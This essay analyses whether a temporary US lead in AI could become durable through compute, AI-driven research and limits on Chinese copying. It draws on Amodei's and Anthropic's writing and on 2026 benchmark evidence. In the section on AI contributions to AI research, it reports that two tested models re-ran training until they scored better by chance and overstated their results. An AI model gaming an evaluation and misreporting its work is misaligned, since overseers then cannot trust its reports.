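# Can a short AI lead become permanent? Dario Amodei's claim and the objections to it

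## What Amodei claimed about a temporary lead

Dario Amodei is a co-founder and the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. Between October 2024 and May 2026, he and his company published several texts on the contest between the United States and China over AI. They repeatedly argued that if the US and its allies are ahead when AI becomes very powerful, even for a short time, they may be able to stay ahead, because AI systems can help build better AI systems. This is one of Amodei's reasons for wanting to keep America's best chips out of China. Critics doubt that such a lead would grow or that better models bring lasting power over a rival, and they think China might catch up by copying.

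Amodei presented the idea as a possibility. His wording changed over those nineteen months, and his company's ended up firmer than his own.

"Very powerful" here refers to what Amodei called "powerful AI" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He defined it as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. The hardware that trained it could run millions of copies, at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

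### The entente

Much of that essay is about what AI could do for health and poverty, but the section on peace and governance is gloomier. Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by its nature, and he worries that it will make propaganda and surveillance much better. He therefore thinks democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives. His "current guess" at how to get it is an "entente strategy", a name he credits to a then forthcoming paper from RAND, an American policy research institute. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and to the machines that make them. The aim is a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one".

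The coalition would use this advantage to gain "robust military superiority" (the stick) and offer a share in the benefits of powerful AI to countries that support it (the carrot). Amodei likens this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries sign up, the holdouts would grow more isolated, until even the worst adversaries would do better to stop competing and take the same bargain. If all of this works, the democracies "may be able to parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage". Amodei calls the best case an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union fell apart and liberal democracy seemed to have won for good. He warns that it would be very difficult to achieve.

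In this first version, diplomacy makes the advantage last. The passage doesn't mention AI that builds better AI. In a footnote elsewhere in the essay, Amodei says he expects such self-improvement but guesses that its effect "will be smaller than you might imagine", because things other than intelligence come to limit what more intelligence can achieve. The footnote is about the speed of science, not geopolitics, but it is slightly at odds with what he wrote three months later.

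### Chips and export controls

In January 2025, the claim that AI progress feeds on itself became central to Amodei's argument. In a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) predicted that the country that made the most progress over the following four years would hold a much stronger position for decades, because AI gains "will likely compound on one another". Matt Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration.

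They were arguing for export controls, the US rules that restrict the sale to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The rules are meant to limit China's compute, the computing power that companies use to train, run and experiment on AI models. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, explained the reasoning to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) argued that China is investing heavily in energy, talent and compute but lags meaningfully only in compute, because it cannot make enough good chips at home.

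By Chhabra's account, the first Trump administration restricted exports of chip-making equipment and of supplies to important Chinese firms such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. It also pressed the Netherlands to withhold the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, without which China struggles to make advanced chips at scale. In October 2022 the Biden administration widened the rules for advanced chips and equipment. Those rules still allowed exports of the H800, a chip from the American designer Nvidia, until an update in October 2023. As of May 2026, the law did not cover remote use, so a Chinese company could still rent time on a controlled chip in a data centre abroad, even though it could not buy one.

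### A bipolar or a unipolar world

Later that January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and Nvidia's share price fell by around 17%. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls had become more important, even though they might seem pointless if a Chinese company could come this close to American models at lower cost.

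Amodei argues that the cost of training a model of any given quality falls steadily, by his guess about fourfold a year, and he places DeepSeek's models roughly on that trend. Companies spend the savings on training smarter models because those are worth so much, so the cost of a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at the time, keeps rising. Amodei expected this to continue until AI is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things. He thought building such AI would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He expected several American companies to have the chips, and thought that whether China would have them depended mainly on export controls.

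If China gets millions of chips, Amodei expects a "bipolar world" in which the US and China both have powerful AI and make extremely rapid advances in science and technology. He does not expect the balance to hold, because equally good models would not give the two countries equal power. China could probably direct more talent, money and attention to military uses, and it has a large industrial base. It might then take a commanding lead in everything.

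Amodei writes that if China cannot get the chips, the world will be unipolar, "at least temporarily", and only the US and its allies will have such models. It is "unclear whether the unipolar world will last", but his central claim is that there is "at least the possibility" that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". The mechanism is now recursive self-improvement rather than diplomacy, with AI systems doing a growing share of the research that produces their successors. The US and its allies "might" then take a long-lasting lead on the world stage. In the op-ed three weeks earlier, he had called this compounding "likely", while in the essay he calls it a possibility. In a footnote to "durable advantage", he also limits the purpose, saying that he wants to keep China from "gaining military dominance", not to deny it the medical and scientific benefits of AI.

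### The firmer version of 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei returned to the feedback loop with more urgency. AI was by then writing much of Anthropic's code, and he thought models might be only a year or two from building the next generation without human help. Whoever leads at that stage might be able to widen their lead, a danger he calls a "runaway advantage". He worries most about an authoritarian country reaching the loop first.

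In the same essay, Amodei thinks that denying China chips can slow it down by a few years at most, because it will eventually build its own. Export controls therefore supply only a temporary lead, and any lasting lead has to come from what the leader does with those years. One use he proposes is to "spend" some of them on building AI more carefully.

Anthropic's policy paper of 14 May 2026 drops much of the hedging. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) sets out the mechanism in steps:

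- Better algorithms multiply the value of compute but do not replace it.
- Finding better algorithms itself takes compute, because researchers find them by running experiments, and a laboratory with more chips can run more of them.
- As frontier models take over more of the research, the loop tightens.

Anthropic concludes that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage, and from there into a durable lead", stating as fact what Amodei had described as a possibility.

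Anthropic's target is more modest than the mechanism might suggest. It puts the American lead in May 2026 at "at least several months", and writes that it "may be possible" to lock in 12 to 24 months by 2028. That depends on Washington tightening the controls, stopping chip smuggling, and curbing distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). In the hopeful scenario, China would not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and the lead would still be growing. The scenario also includes the diplomacy of 2024, with a commanding lead making the US a more attractive partner, more partners bringing a larger market and more influence over the rules, and talent continuing to move to where the best models are.

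In the other scenario, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster across its economy and armed forces. Anthropic lists four fronts in the competition: model intelligence, domestic adoption, global distribution, and political stability during the economic transition. It ranks intelligence first but does not think it sufficient. Chhabra had made a similar point to the Senate, saying that America could quickly get ahead in building models and still lose "the marathon for durable strategic advantage" if its companies and agencies were slow to adopt them.

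Anthropic also objects to the word "race" because it gives "the false impression that there is a finish line". This objection is consistent with talk of a durable lead if "durable" describes a gap that persists while both sides keep advancing. On that reading, nobody wins permanently, and the leader has to keep defending its lead.

### Three kinds of lead

Readers of these texts, friendly and hostile, often run together three different things.

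A lead in time is the number of months before the follower reaches a level that the leader has already reached. Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months is a lead in time. A lead in capability is how much more the leader's models can do than the follower's on the same day. A country a year behind has nearly the same tools as the leader when progress is slow, but can have far weaker ones when progress is fast. A lead in capability can therefore grow while the lead in time stays the same.

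What Amodei calls a "durable advantage" is a lead that outlasts the circumstances that produced it. He attributes the US lead to China's shortage of chips, which he expects to end. He gives no formal test of durability, but his account suggests that the advantage would be durable if the US were still well ahead after China had plenty of good chips of its own.

The strongest of the three is a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines it more specifically as having an effective answer to every possible move by one's opponents. A country can be ahead for decades without coming near such an advantage. The US has long had overwhelming military superiority over North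 Korea but has not been able to dictate to it.

Some writers do expect a short lead to become decisive, most clearly Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as finding it plausible, if AI progress becomes explosive, that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Others have grouped Amodei with him. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of racing to build superintelligence, quotes Amodei's "robust military superiority" straight after Aschenbrenner's "complete dominance", as if both men assumed a decisive military advantage. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, reports that people who favour the entente privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

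Amodei and Anthropic want policy to secure a lead measured in time, and they think it achievable. Amodei considers a durable advantage possible, and Anthropic, in 2026, treats it as the expected result of a compute lead. Neither claims that the US would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Even the "eternal 1991" falls short of that, since in the actual 1991 Moscow kept its nuclear weapons and nobody could give it orders. Amodei comes closest in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he is not certain that nuclear deterrence would hold against a country of geniuses, and writes that a coalition predominant in AI could "contain" autocracies as well as defend itself. He treats the possible failure of deterrence as a risk too serious to ignore, but admits that deterrence may work.

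### The argument in four premises

Amodei never sets out the argument formally. Pieced together from his texts and his company's, it has four premises and the conclusion that a temporary American lead could become a durable advantage.

1. **Export controls keep a compute lead.** The US and its allies hold on to far more computing power than China through the period in which powerful AI arrives. Amodei expects the controls to buy a few years at most.
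2. **AI research by AI makes that lead grow.** More compute allows more experiments and more AI researchers, which produce better models, which in turn speed up the research. The leader must gain more from this loop than the follower gains from its own.
3. **The follower cannot copy the results quickly.** In January 2025 Amodei took no position on reports that Chinese companies were distilling Western models. By May 2026 Anthropic had made the prevention of distillation a condition of the 12 to 24 months.
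4. **Better models give power that lasts.** The leader turns its superior AI into military, economic or diplomatic strength that the follower cannot cancel simply by building equally good models a year or two later.

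## Whether a compute lead grows when AI does AI research

A compute lead grows only if the leader gains more from AI-run research than the follower does. Chips already limit how many experiments a laboratory can run, and once its researchers are copies of a model, chips also limit how many researchers it has. If these researchers reduce the compute needed to train or run models, the laboratory can do more research with the same chips, and the next improvement comes sooner.

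Good human researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips, but that gets harder as models take over the work. The follower also uses its own AI to do AI research, so it improves too. Whether it falls further behind depends on how many fewer chips it has, how much more research extra chips make possible, and how quickly good ideas get harder to find.

### The size of the compute gap

The US has about nine times as much AI compute as China, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought. But the American compute is split among several competing companies, so Parrack puts a leading American lab's advantage over a Chinese counterpart at only about 3.5 to 1. The smaller ratio matters more for the speed of research, unless one country's labs pool their chips and the other's don't.

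Anthropic's May 2026 paper gives starker figures, citing an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures compare two manufacturers rather than the compute available to each country. Nvidia sells to the whole world, and Chinese companies use Nvidia chips, some of them smuggled or rented abroad, as well as Huawei's. American labs also use chips that Google and Amazon design. The figures cover only new production, so they are a better guide to where the gap is going than to its present size. Another study Anthropic cites estimates that the US would have roughly 11 times China's compute if it tightened its controls, which is fairly close to Parrack's figure.

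### A simple model of the loop

A short equation can illustrate what a compute gap would do, but not forecast it, because nobody knows the right values to use.

Let A be the efficiency of a lab's software, meaning how much AI work the lab gets out of each chip. Let C be its compute, which stays fixed. The amount of research the lab can do is then C times A, because doubling either one doubles the number of AI researchers and experiments it can run. The software improves at the rate

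dA/dt = k C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

where k is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent λ is the return to doing more research in parallel. If λ were 1, twice as many AI researchers would make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work and have to wait for each other's results. The exponent β is how fast ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

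Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute may give "something like 1.9x faster research" when both labs have equally good models. The equation gives the same answer if λ is 0.5, since the square root of 3.5 is about 1.9. At that rate, progress that takes the leader 12 months takes the follower about 22, so if the two started level, the leader would be ten months ahead after a year. If the leader started several months ahead, as Anthropic thinks the US was in May 2026, it would probably be more than a year ahead by then, within the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for.

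This lead in time grows the same way for any value of β. But β determines how much better the leader's software is at any moment, and there are three cases.

Suppose first that β is larger than λ, so that ideas get harder to find faster than the extra research power can make up for, and progress slows. If two labs have equal compute, a head start fades, because the follower stays the same number of months behind but those months bring less and less progress. If the leader has more compute, its lead in capability is bounded. With λ at 0.5 and β at 1, for example, a lab with 3.5 times the compute would end up with software at most about 3.5 times as efficient as the follower's.

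If β equals λ, each lab's software improves by a steady percentage a year. A head start then remains a fixed ratio between the two labs' software efficiency if they have equal compute, and the ratio grows every year if the leader has more. With the same 3.5 to 1 compute edge, if the follower's software doubled in efficiency each year, the leader's would improve about 3.7-fold, and the ratio between them would grow by a factor of about 1.8 a year.

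If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster, until progress hits some ceiling, such as the best that any software can do on those chips. Even a small head start can become an enormous gap, but the follower eventually reaches the ceiling too. If the leader gets there in 12 months, the follower gets there in about 22, and from then on their software is equally good. The leader would have had vastly better AI for perhaps ten months.

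The model treats C as fixed, but Amodei himself expects China to make enough good chips eventually. If China caught up in compute, the American lead in software would fade if λ were smaller than β, persist as a fixed ratio if the two were equal, and keep widening until the leader reached the ceiling if λ were larger. So a compute lead can grow for years without becoming a durable advantage. AI research alone can make the advantage durable only if λ is at least as large as β, and even then a ceiling would end it. Otherwise the leader has to use its temporary lead to gain something that better Chinese software would not undo.

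Parrack instead concludes from the compute gap that the US can slow down without losing its lead. An American lab could match China's research speed with a fraction of its compute and use the rest for safety and security. It could also use twice as much compute for research as China and still increase its lead. Parrack adds that compute is useful even if the two countries' models are equally good, because the country with more chips can run more AI. If China used half its compute for research and the US matched that amount, the US would have roughly 17 times as much compute left as China for everything else. All this assumes that China doesn't steal the models.

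### Objections to the loop

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson doubt that recursive self-improvement would give anyone a durable lead. They argue that a durable lead would require exponential growth, whereas diminishing returns are the norm in technology. They expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to become the real limits, and note how quickly China is adding power plants. They think competitors will soon catch up once their own systems start improving themselves, unless self-improvement alone has exponential returns.

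They are right about a competitor with equal compute if β is larger than λ. But they don't explain how a competitor with a third of the chips would catch up, since it would enter the loop later and then move through it at about half the speed. They also point out that scaling laws, the regular relationships between compute and a model's performance, show "log-linear, not exponential, returns", so each further step in performance requires multiplying compute. But if research multiplies software efficiency at a steady rate, performance still rises steadily, and the lab with the faster rate still extends its lead.

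The point about electricity is stronger. By Anthropic's own account, China currently lacks chips but has plenty of energy. Once it can make the chips, it might be able to power more of them than the US can, and the compute gap could reverse.

Another objection is that extra AI researchers may add little. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI researchers tend to herd around popular ideas, so more papers don't necessarily bring faster progress. They also expect AI research to be automated gradually. Herding could be worse among copies of one model, which are likely to produce similar ideas. Herding would mean a low λ in the equation. If λ were 0.2, a lab with 3.5 times the compute would work only about 1.3 times as fast, and the follower would need 15 months instead of 22 to make the progress the leader makes in 12.

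The need to run experiments may also limit research, however many AI researchers a lab has. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, lists compute and the need for real-world data among the bottlenecks that could remain even if agents become good researchers. OpenAI also expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Among OpenAI researchers who run experiments, the number of experiments per person reached a record in August 2026, and OpenAI linked the rise to both its coding agent and a larger supply of compute.

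If this objection is right and experiments are the bottleneck, better AI researchers speed up research less. That weakens the feedback from better software and makes the explosive case less likely. But it also makes the compute gap more important, because a lab with more chips can still run more experiments.

Many new algorithms are "scale-dependent", which means they help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Some past software progress may therefore have depended on growing compute, and a lab with a fixed number of chips could not expect the same rate of progress. Tom Davidson of Forethought concludes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that the effect is real but probably small, because AI companies are likely to measure their algorithmic progress every few months. In a contest between two countries, scale dependence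 would tend to favour the one with the larger training runs, which would gain more from the same algorithm.

### What AI contributed to AI research in 2026

Models could not yet do good AI research on their own in 2026, at least in the most direct tests. The research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a way of improving a model after its initial training. It compared their work with a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to beat a strong existing method.

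OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much its method slowed training. It seems to have done so by copying older methods. The technique Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 devised did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until they got a better score by chance, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data did better but still could not fully reproduce its gain. Owen and Bye take this as a sign that implementing ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them. They also note that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

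Agents did no better when researchers gave them the central questions of two good papers that were not yet public. They managed all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both of the agents' results. AI as Normal Technology attributes the failures to a lack of creativity and judgment, and leaves open how quickly better training could fix that.

Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that AI has sped up research there a great deal without doing it alone. Staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at the company with access to internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of benchmarks had grown about 1.9 times as fast as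 before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's figures to estimate that AI alone had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%, even in their most aggressive model. They now expect AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their estimate of the speed-up depends on METR's figures being right,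 so it is not separate evidence that one occurred.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works this out in steps. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. A model's capability depends on both training compute and software. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
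2. Better software comes from both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments grows no faster either, labour has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a boost of about twelve times, which is close to Cotra's result. If the estimate is right, ten times the labour only doubles the pace, because limits on chips and ideas cancel out most of the gain. Cotra still thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly, because the labour boost should keep growing as the models improve.

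Progress has sped up at OpenAI too. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) looked at how well OpenAI's models predict text from the company's codebase after the first stage of training. The models' prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs and better data also reduce this error, so the measure alone can't show how much of the speedup is due to AI doing research.

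It would be more useful to know whether λ is larger than β, but there is little public evidence on this. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this. A year of faster progress also doesn't show that the loop would sustain itself with a fixed number of chips.

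These findings concern American companies, but whether their lead grows depends on the difference between them and their Chinese rivals. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. The drop could mean that Anthropic is pulling away, but METR offered two other explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

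### Chips or algorithms

Anthropic has also given two different accounts of what drives progress. In May 2026 it wrote that most gains in AI capability had historically come from using more compute. In December its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Both statements can be true, because the one from May covers more than a decade.

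Better data may account for much of what people call algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public datasets and methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used only 10^19 operations, so the split could differ at the frontier.

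In Kaplan's account, the chip shortage hurts China most by limiting its experiments, because progress doesn't come mainly from ever larger training runs. About 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, working at 40% of their peak speed, could carry out a training run of 10^26 operations in a hundred days. Discovering how to train such a good model with so little compute would be harder, because it takes many experiments. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits Anthropic's argument that compute turns into better algorithms. But the resulting lead is more fragile, because a rival that learns the method needs far fewer chips than the lab that had to find it.

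## Whether the follower can copy its way back

A follower short of chips can copy the leader's methods, get hold of its models, or find ways around the chip controls.

### How a lead leaks

The most open way to copy a leader is to use what it publishes. Arbel and Tokson recount how Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and how OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. A follower that learns an idea from a paper still has to build and train a model. Developers of open-weight models give away more. They release the weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough chips can run the model or train it further. DeepSeek built small versions of R1 on Meta's open-weight Llama, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's techniques. But the leading American labs now keep their strongest models closed,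 and by mid-2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese. Hsiao reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) that prominent American developers were building products on them.

A lab can also help its rivals by showing that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI said little about its methods, but competitors now knew that the approach worked at scale, and they moved their effort to it. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. A follower still has to work out the method, but it knows which approach to pursue. The four-month gap slightly understates OpenAI's lead, because OpenAI had announced o3, a stronger successor to o1, a month before R1 came out.

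To distill a stronger model, a lab needs a decent model of its own and enough access to the stronger one to collect a huge number of answers. The lab gets some of the stronger model's abilities, but not its weights or the method that produced them. Anthropic adds that Chinese labs use American models as tools in their own AI research. That could reduce the advantage the leader gets from the feedback loop, because a follower that can use the leader's model gets some of the benefit of the leader's better software.

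A thief who steals a model's weights immediately gets everything the model can do and needs only enough chips to run it, but doesn't learn how to make the next one. Stolen research secrets take longer to use but can improve every later model. Researchers can also take secrets with them when they change employers. Arvind Narayanan, quoted in MIT Technology Review, thinks nobody can keep this kind of knowledge secret at such a scale.

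Smuggled chips and rented data centres reduce the compute gap directly, though they transfer no knowledge. Anthropic cites US charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others for diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. It also cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips, and that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres.

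### How copying limits a lead

If the follower can reproduce any model within a fixed time of its release, it never lags the leader's released models by more than that time, however fast the leader's research is. Suppose copying takes at most six months, the two start level, and the leader has 3.5 times the compute. The follower might need about 22 months on its own to make the progress the leader makes in 12, but by copying it would need at most 18, the leader's 12 plus six to copy. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would be out of reach.

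The limit applies only to the lead in time. If progress becomes four times as fast, six months bring as much progress as 24 months did before, so the lead in capability can grow a lot while L stays the same. The capability lead would shrink again once progress slowed, and if the leader reached a ceiling, the follower would reach it at most L months later.

L can also change. If each new generation takes more compute to train, even by distillation, a lab short of chips will need longer to copy it. Better AI engineers would make copying quicker.

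The leader can also delay copying by withholding its model. A rival cannot distil a model it cannot query, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. If a lab used a model internally for four months before releasing it, and a rival then took six months to copy it, the rival would be ten months behind. A rival could still avoid this delay by stealing the model. Withholding models also hinders a country that wants the rest of the world to adopt its AI.

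### The gap since January 2025

In January 2025 Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's V3 came close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. If copying limits the lead, the lag should have stayed roughly constant since then, even though American progress has sped up. Most measurements fit this, but they give different figures for the lag.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index and measures how long Chinese models take to match the scores of earlier American ones. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scored 144.6, a little below the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3, released that April. The margins of error overlap, so a small difference in scores can move the estimated lag by months.

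The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a method from educational testing, in which models are the students and benchmark tasks are the exam questions. Each model i has an ability θ_i, each task j has a difficulty δ_j, and the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j))

CAISI estimates how able each model is and how difficult each task is by finding the values that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then looks for the American model with about the same ability as the model being tested. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older.

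DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only about two months. That figure differs from CAISI's largely because of the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 nearly matched the best American model in mathematics, but it scored 44% on CAISI's unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and developers cannot easily train for a test they have not seen, so CAISI's figure is probably the better guide to general ability.

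CAISI's scores also show that an eight-month lag can mean a large gap in capability. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4, and every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. If DeepSeek V4 solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

The lag looked shorter that summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cybersecurity it matched a model only four months older. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models in a test of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Interconnects' *Kimi K3: the open weights escalation* estimated the new gap at perhaps three to five months, down from a debated six to nine.

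Kimi K3 did worse on other tests. The British and American governments' testers asked it to write programs that exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. These tests cover only hacking, but *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* notes that the model's unofficial score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the Chinese trend line, which suggests that K3 was about as good as one should have expected.

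Press reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" in 2026, with Anthropic's top model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. But a few per cent on a benchmark may represent a week of progress or a year. Scores also bunch together near the top of an easy test, so the percentage can shrink while the lag in months stays the same.

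Most of the 2026 estimates that testers and analysts give in months are between three and eight. Some do not strictly compare countries. For January to May, for example, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation might push the Chinese lag to nine months. Even that is within the range Amodei gave in January 2025. The lead in time has therefore not clearly grown, and may have shrunk a little.

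### How much distillation explains

A steady lag doesn't prove that Chinese labs keep up by copying. They may also have sped up their own research.

Anthropic thinks Chinese labs have stayed close because of their talent, access to American chips, and distillation. It has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Arbel and Tokson, who cite these figures, add that DeepSeek's V3 repeatedly called itself ChatGPT and reproduced GPT-4's jokes. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported.

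Reuters then reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They show Chinese organisations using increasingly sophisticated ways to train on the output of American models, according to AsiaOne's version of the story, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

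All of this is good evidence that distillation is common, but not that it accounts for most of what Chinese models can do. A count of exchanges doesn't measure how much a model improved by training on them. The people making the estimates also have a stake in the answer. Anthropic sells the models that its rivals are copying and wants tighter controls, while Chinese developers would like credit for their own work. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* says distillation from Claude is clearly part of K3's success but nowhere near all of it, and attributes much of the improvement to the model's size.

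tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the US. They want to know what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. If Chinese progress depends heavily on American models, it would slow down too. For Amodei's argument the same split matters in a different way, since only the part that comes from the US would disappear if the leaks were closed.

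### Whether the leaks can be closed

Anthropic thinks distillation campaigns can be curbed, at least enough to lengthen the lead. It wants Congress to make clear that they are illegal, and American labs to share information about them with each other and with the government. It also argues that tighter chip controls would help limit copying, because a lab needs a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively.

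That minimum may be low. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, with a lag of about six months. Whether it relied on distillation or its own research, the tenfold difference in spending did not keep it further behind. The difference might matter more if copying a future model takes far more compute.

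Some technological leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson consider extreme ultraviolet lithography and stealth aircraft the strongest counter-examples to their view that knowledge leaks. They argue that those leads depend on factories, huge investments and manufacturing skill that nobody can fully write down, whereas AI advances spread through papers, public access to models and the hiring of researchers. Schneider and Mittelsteadt similarly argue in *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* that Chinese firms have struggled to turn blueprints into a commercial jet but learn quickly from other people's software. By this reasoning, the part of the American lead most likely to last is the ability to make advanced chips. That supports export controls, but it also means that better algorithms are unlikely to give a lasting advantage.

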